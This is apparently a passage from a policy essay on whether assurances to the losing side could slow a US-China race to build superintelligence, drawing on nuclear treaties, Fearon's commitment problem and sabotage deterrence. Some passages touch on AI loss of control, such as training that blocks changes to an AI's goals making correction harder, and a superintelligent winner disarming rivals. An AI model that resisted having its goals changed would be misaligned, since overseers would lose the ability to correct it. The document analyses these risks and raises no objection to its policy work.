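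Some of their suggestions need no new technology. For example, Congress could insist on a say before any first strike, including a covert one. The law would need careful drafting, because an AI-enabled strike might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours. A 2014 war powers bill covered only combat operations by members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week.

Developers could also train AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty and refuse to help with an unprovoked attack. A rival would have to verify that every powerful American system had this training, that nobody had removed it, and that there were no secret systems without it. It would also want to know that the AI wouldn't help build a successor without the restriction. Patell and Guest note that preserving the restriction across generations would probably mean preventing people from changing the AI's goals.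 But people may need to change those goals if the AI starts to misbehave, so a guarantee against conquest could make loss of control more likely.

More speculative ideas include weapons that physically can't fire until an enemy attacks, and an automatic shutdown of the winner's military data centres if it strikes first. Both depend on sensors that can detect who started a war. The owner would have a reason to make the sensors register a false attack, and its enemies to hide a real one.

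### A loser that can still defend itself

A loser that could still do the winner terrible harm would depend less on the winner's good behaviour. For China, Russia or the United States, that mainly means nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. A state could protect them with decoys, better concealment and isolated control systems, all of which Fearon expects. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might in some respects make nuclear forces harder to destroy.

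The leader could help by leaving those forces alone. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited each side's missile defences. Each left itself open to retaliation so that the other would have less reason to build more missiles or strike first. The United States withdrew in 2002. A similar treaty on AI might restrict missile shields or submarine-tracking systems, but inspectors would find it much harder to check what a general-purpose AI was doing than to count interceptors.

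Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally would need some other protection, perhaps very good defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. The leader could share some of those defences at little risk to itself. Dennis and colleagues cite the modest precedent of the United States giving other governments, including China's, tracking data that helps prevent satellite collisions.

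### Persuading leaders that they have less to fear

Leaders may exaggerate how bad losing would be. Panickssery suspects that many Americans confuse losing prestige with being conquered. If leaders have made the same mistake, better analysis might calm them without any concession from the rival. They may also underestimate what a latecomer can gain. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a lagging country might benefit from the first developer's work, possibly so much that coming second would be better than coming first.

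A rival cannot easily convince a state that it is harmless, because a government planning conquest would say the same thing. The state's own intelligence services or military planners would be more convincing, but their advice would compete with that of people who gain from alarm. Rendall and colleagues trace much of the lobbying behind the race narrative to the technology industry and compare it with earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and an interest in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats.

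Persuading leaders that losing would be less bad than they fear is useful only if it is true. If a rival would impose a permanent tyranny, convincing leaders otherwise might slow the race but leave their people worse off.

### The nuclear bargain

The closest precedent for trading technology for restraint began in December 1953, when President Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations. He proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and other materials to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. The agency opened in 1957, but it became much more important as an inspector than as a source of nuclear fuel. The United States mostly made separate deals with individual countries, supplying research reactors and training foreign scientists.

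The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, turned the offer into a wider bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and required countries with the technology to help spread it. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

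The civilian half of the bargain delivered some benefits, but far fewer than the enthusiasts of the 1950s expected. About thirty countries now have nuclear power stations, which generate roughly a tenth of the world's electricity. Many more have benefited from nuclear medicine and the agency's technical help. However, suppliers became more cautious after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States tightened its export conditions by law in 1978, then stopped supplying fuel for an Indian power station despite a contract that ran until 1993. Disarmament has gone even worse. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of their Cold War warheads, but no country that signed the treaty as a nuclear power has given up its arsenal.

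The bargain did better at limiting the spread of weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Dennis and colleagues count bargains of this kind as successes, but civilian reactors may not have contributed much to the restraint. Security probably mattered more than cheap electricity to governments that seriously considered a bomb. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programmes in the 1970s.

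The deal also required nothing comparable of the two leading competitors. Washington and Moscow kept their weapons and built more while discouraging other countries from starting. A bargain to slow an AI race would have to restrain the United States and China. A reactor programme can bring a country closer to a bomb, but inspectors can measure how much uranium it has and how highly enriched it is. Civilian and military uses of AI would be harder to tell apart, because the same model might design both vaccines and weapons.

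### When the winner can break its word

In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), Fearon asks why states fight when war is costly and some settlement would leave both sides better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is about to become much stronger will later be able to demand more than it does today. It may sincerely promise not to, but nothing will force it to keep the promise. The other state may then prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

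Fearon uses Finland to illustrate a related problem. In 1939 Stalin demanded islands and border territory near Leningrad and offered a larger area elsewhere in exchange. The Finns feared that the concession would leave them weaker when he demanded more. They refused, and the Soviet Union invaded. A state that stops its AI programme in return for a promise faces the same problem, because the programme would help it resist if the other side broke the promise.

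Ukraine's experience will make governments warier of relying on promises. In 1994 it agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine had never had full control of the weapons, so it may have given up less than it seems. Even so, critics would certainly cite Ukraine if a Chinese or American official proposed trading a real advantage for a written assurance.

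Suppose L, the value of a safe loss, is 0.3 without a deal and 0.7 if the winner keeps a promise to be generous. In the first section's example, conceding beats racing when L is above about 0.64. For conceding to be the better choice, a government would therefore have to be at least 84% sure that the winner would keep its word. If the deal promised an L of 0.9, 56% would be enough, provided that this promise was equally believable.

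The loser may not be able to trust the winner's promises, because some are more tempting to break than others. If output has grown a hundredfold, the winner gains little by withholding 1% of it from the loser. It could gain much more by disarming the loser, whose missiles might still threaten its cities. The winner is therefore most tempted to break its promises about security, which are the ones the loser most needs it to keep. Promises of money are easier to believe, but a loser with no power could do nothing if a new ruler stopped paying.

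Another difficulty, according to Patell and Guest, is that the winner's intentions might change. One president could make a promise that a successor has to keep, and even the same person might behave differently after gaining enormous power. A state also can't prove its good intentions by spending money on gestures, because a government that secretly planned conquest would gladly pay for them too. It would have even more to gain than a peaceful government from not being attacked before its AI was ready.

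A penalty that falls only on whoever breaks a promise works better, if they would lose at least as much as they could gain by conquest. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a neutral country and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. But the stake might soon be small relative to the economy. A trillion dollars is about 3% of American output today and would be about 0.03% if the economy grew a hundredfold. An aggressor with a superintelligence might also take the chips back.

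Of the four approaches, leaving the loser able to defend itself handles the commitment problem best, because the loser doesn't have to trust the winner's word. As long as the loser's weapons work, breaking the bargain remains dangerous for the winner. But they might not work against a superintelligence, and people most fear a winner that could safely disarm everyone. Legal limits and promised shares are weakest against such a winner, unless it has built the limits into its own machines and others can verify them. Persuasion doesn't require a promise, but its message has to be true for some other reason, such as that the lead wouldn't be decisive.

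Imperfect assurances can still be useful. Patell and Guest argue that rivals will be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one and whether it would use it for conquest. Suppose Beijing thinks being conquered would be ten times as bad as a preventive war that was sure to succeed, so it would attack if it put the chance of conquest above 10%. If it puts the chances of those three things at 50%, 60% and 50%, the combined chance is 15%. Assurances that lowered the last figure to 30% would bring the combined chance down to 9%, and Beijing would hold off even though it still trusted Washington very little.

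The assurances might not have to last for ever, either. If Beijing expected to catch up within five years, it would mainly need to feel safe until then.

### Milder defeat and the threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on fear of sabotage to restrain dangerous AI projects. The threat of sabotage is credible only if states badly want to stop one another. A state that expected defeat to be tolerable might decide that attacking a data centre wasn't worth the risk of retaliation. Patell and Guest would welcome this, because they want to avoid preventive attacks, but someone who thinks the threat of attack keeps governments careful would be alarmed.

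Both could be right, depending on how dangerous the rival's project is and how much the state would lose by sabotaging it. Suppose a state values a world without superintelligence as highly as a safe win, and sabotage would certainly prevent superintelligence. The largest loss it would accept to stop the rival is then 1 minus the value of letting the rival finish. The following figures, on the 0-to-1 scale, use invented odds of control.

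| | Careful rival (90% chance of control) | Reckless rival (60% chance of control) |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh defeat (L = 0.2) | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Mild defeat (L = 0.8) | 0.28 | 0.52 |

A state that expects a harsh defeat would accept almost as large a loss to stop a careful rival as to stop a reckless one. The rival can't avoid sabotage by taking more care, so the threat gives it little reason to be careful. If defeat would be mild and the state would lose 0.4 by carrying out sabotage, it would attack only the reckless project. The threat would then encourage caution, which is presumably what supporters of deterrence want.

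If the downside of sabotage were 0.6, however, the state that expected a mild defeat would let even the reckless rival continue, despite a 40% risk of losing control. A milder defeat therefore improves deterrence when the downside of sabotage is fairly small, but could ruin it when the downside is large. The downside might be very large against a nuclear power with well-protected data centres.

Sharing could also weaken resistance that falls short of sabotage. A country that received a tenth of its income from the leader's AI might hesitate to demand inspections, especially if the leader could cut off the money. Foreign investors might also have mixed loyalties, since under Bostrom's scheme they would profit if the company succeeded quickly. Their shares would give them little extra reason to want safety, because an extinction-level disaster would kill them whether or not they owned any.

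The leader could reverse some of this by agreeing to lose something if it behaved recklessly. Dennis and colleagues suggest making access to AI's benefits conditional on following safety rules, but they mainly mean rules for the countries receiving the benefits. A bargain meant to slow a race would also have to bind the leader. For instance, the leader might have to hand over a much larger share if outside inspectors found that it had skipped agreed tests.

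### Racing for money or glory

Making defeat less harmful would not slow a race that isn't driven by fear of defeat. An American AI company that falls behind another American company loses customers, investors and staff, and its executives may lose a fortune, but they don't come under foreign rule. The Windfall Clause, under which companies would commit to donating part of any extremely large profits, would reduce the prize, but even half of such a profit would be a strong incentive to race.

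Nations also compete for prestige. In 1966, at the height of the Moon race, NASA took up more than 4% of American federal spending. The race grew out of the Cold War, but Americans would have been in little more danger if a Soviet cosmonaut had reached the Moon first. Kennedy suggested a joint expedition in 1963, but the Soviet Union didn't accept. A leader who wants to be remembered for building the first superintelligence would similarly have little interest in a guaranteed share of someone else's.

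Easing the fear of defeat could still help indirectly. Companies that dislike regulation often warn that it would let China win, and Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has also cited the danger of losing ground. If losing to China looked less terrible, that argument would be less persuasive, and a government that wanted to make its own companies slow down would find it easier to do so.

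### When the race would slow

The plan is most likely to work if both governments are racing mainly out of fear and already take loss of control seriously. If one of them thinks the risk of losing control is negligible, making defeat less harmful leaves it with slightly less to gain from winning but still no reason to stop. The state that is behind needs the assurance most, since it is more likely to lose and more tempted to gamble.

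The assurance also has to be large enough to change the decision to race. In the first section's example, raising L from 0.2 to 0.5 wouldn't change it, but raising L to 0.7 would. Smaller improvements could still make competitors somewhat more careful, as they do in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, where safety is a matter of degree.

Timing matters because the leader's promises become less credible as its lead grows. While each side can still hurt the other, they can exchange small concessions and see whether the other follows through. The leader could begin by sharing medicines and money, accept limits on systems that threaten nuclear forces, and let inspectors in before asking the laggard to close anything important. The laggard could pause parts of its programme without dismantling them, so it could restart them if the leader cheated. If the leader might gain a decisive advantage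 within months, there may be too little time for these exchanges.

Finally, other states must still be able to object to a reckless project. They would need reliable information about how safely the leader was working and some way to stop it that was less destructive than war. Otherwise, making defeat less harmful might slow the state that was behind while the leader carried on as before. The total risk would then fall only if the leader used its larger lead to work more carefully.

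Rendall and colleagues favour joint research on AI safety, which might succeed even if governments couldn't agree on anything else. It would make whoever finished first more likely to keep control of their AI, and it wouldn't depend on a promise that the winner could break afterwards. But it would leave the loser just as afraid of the winner, and a government that thought the technology had become safer might race harder.
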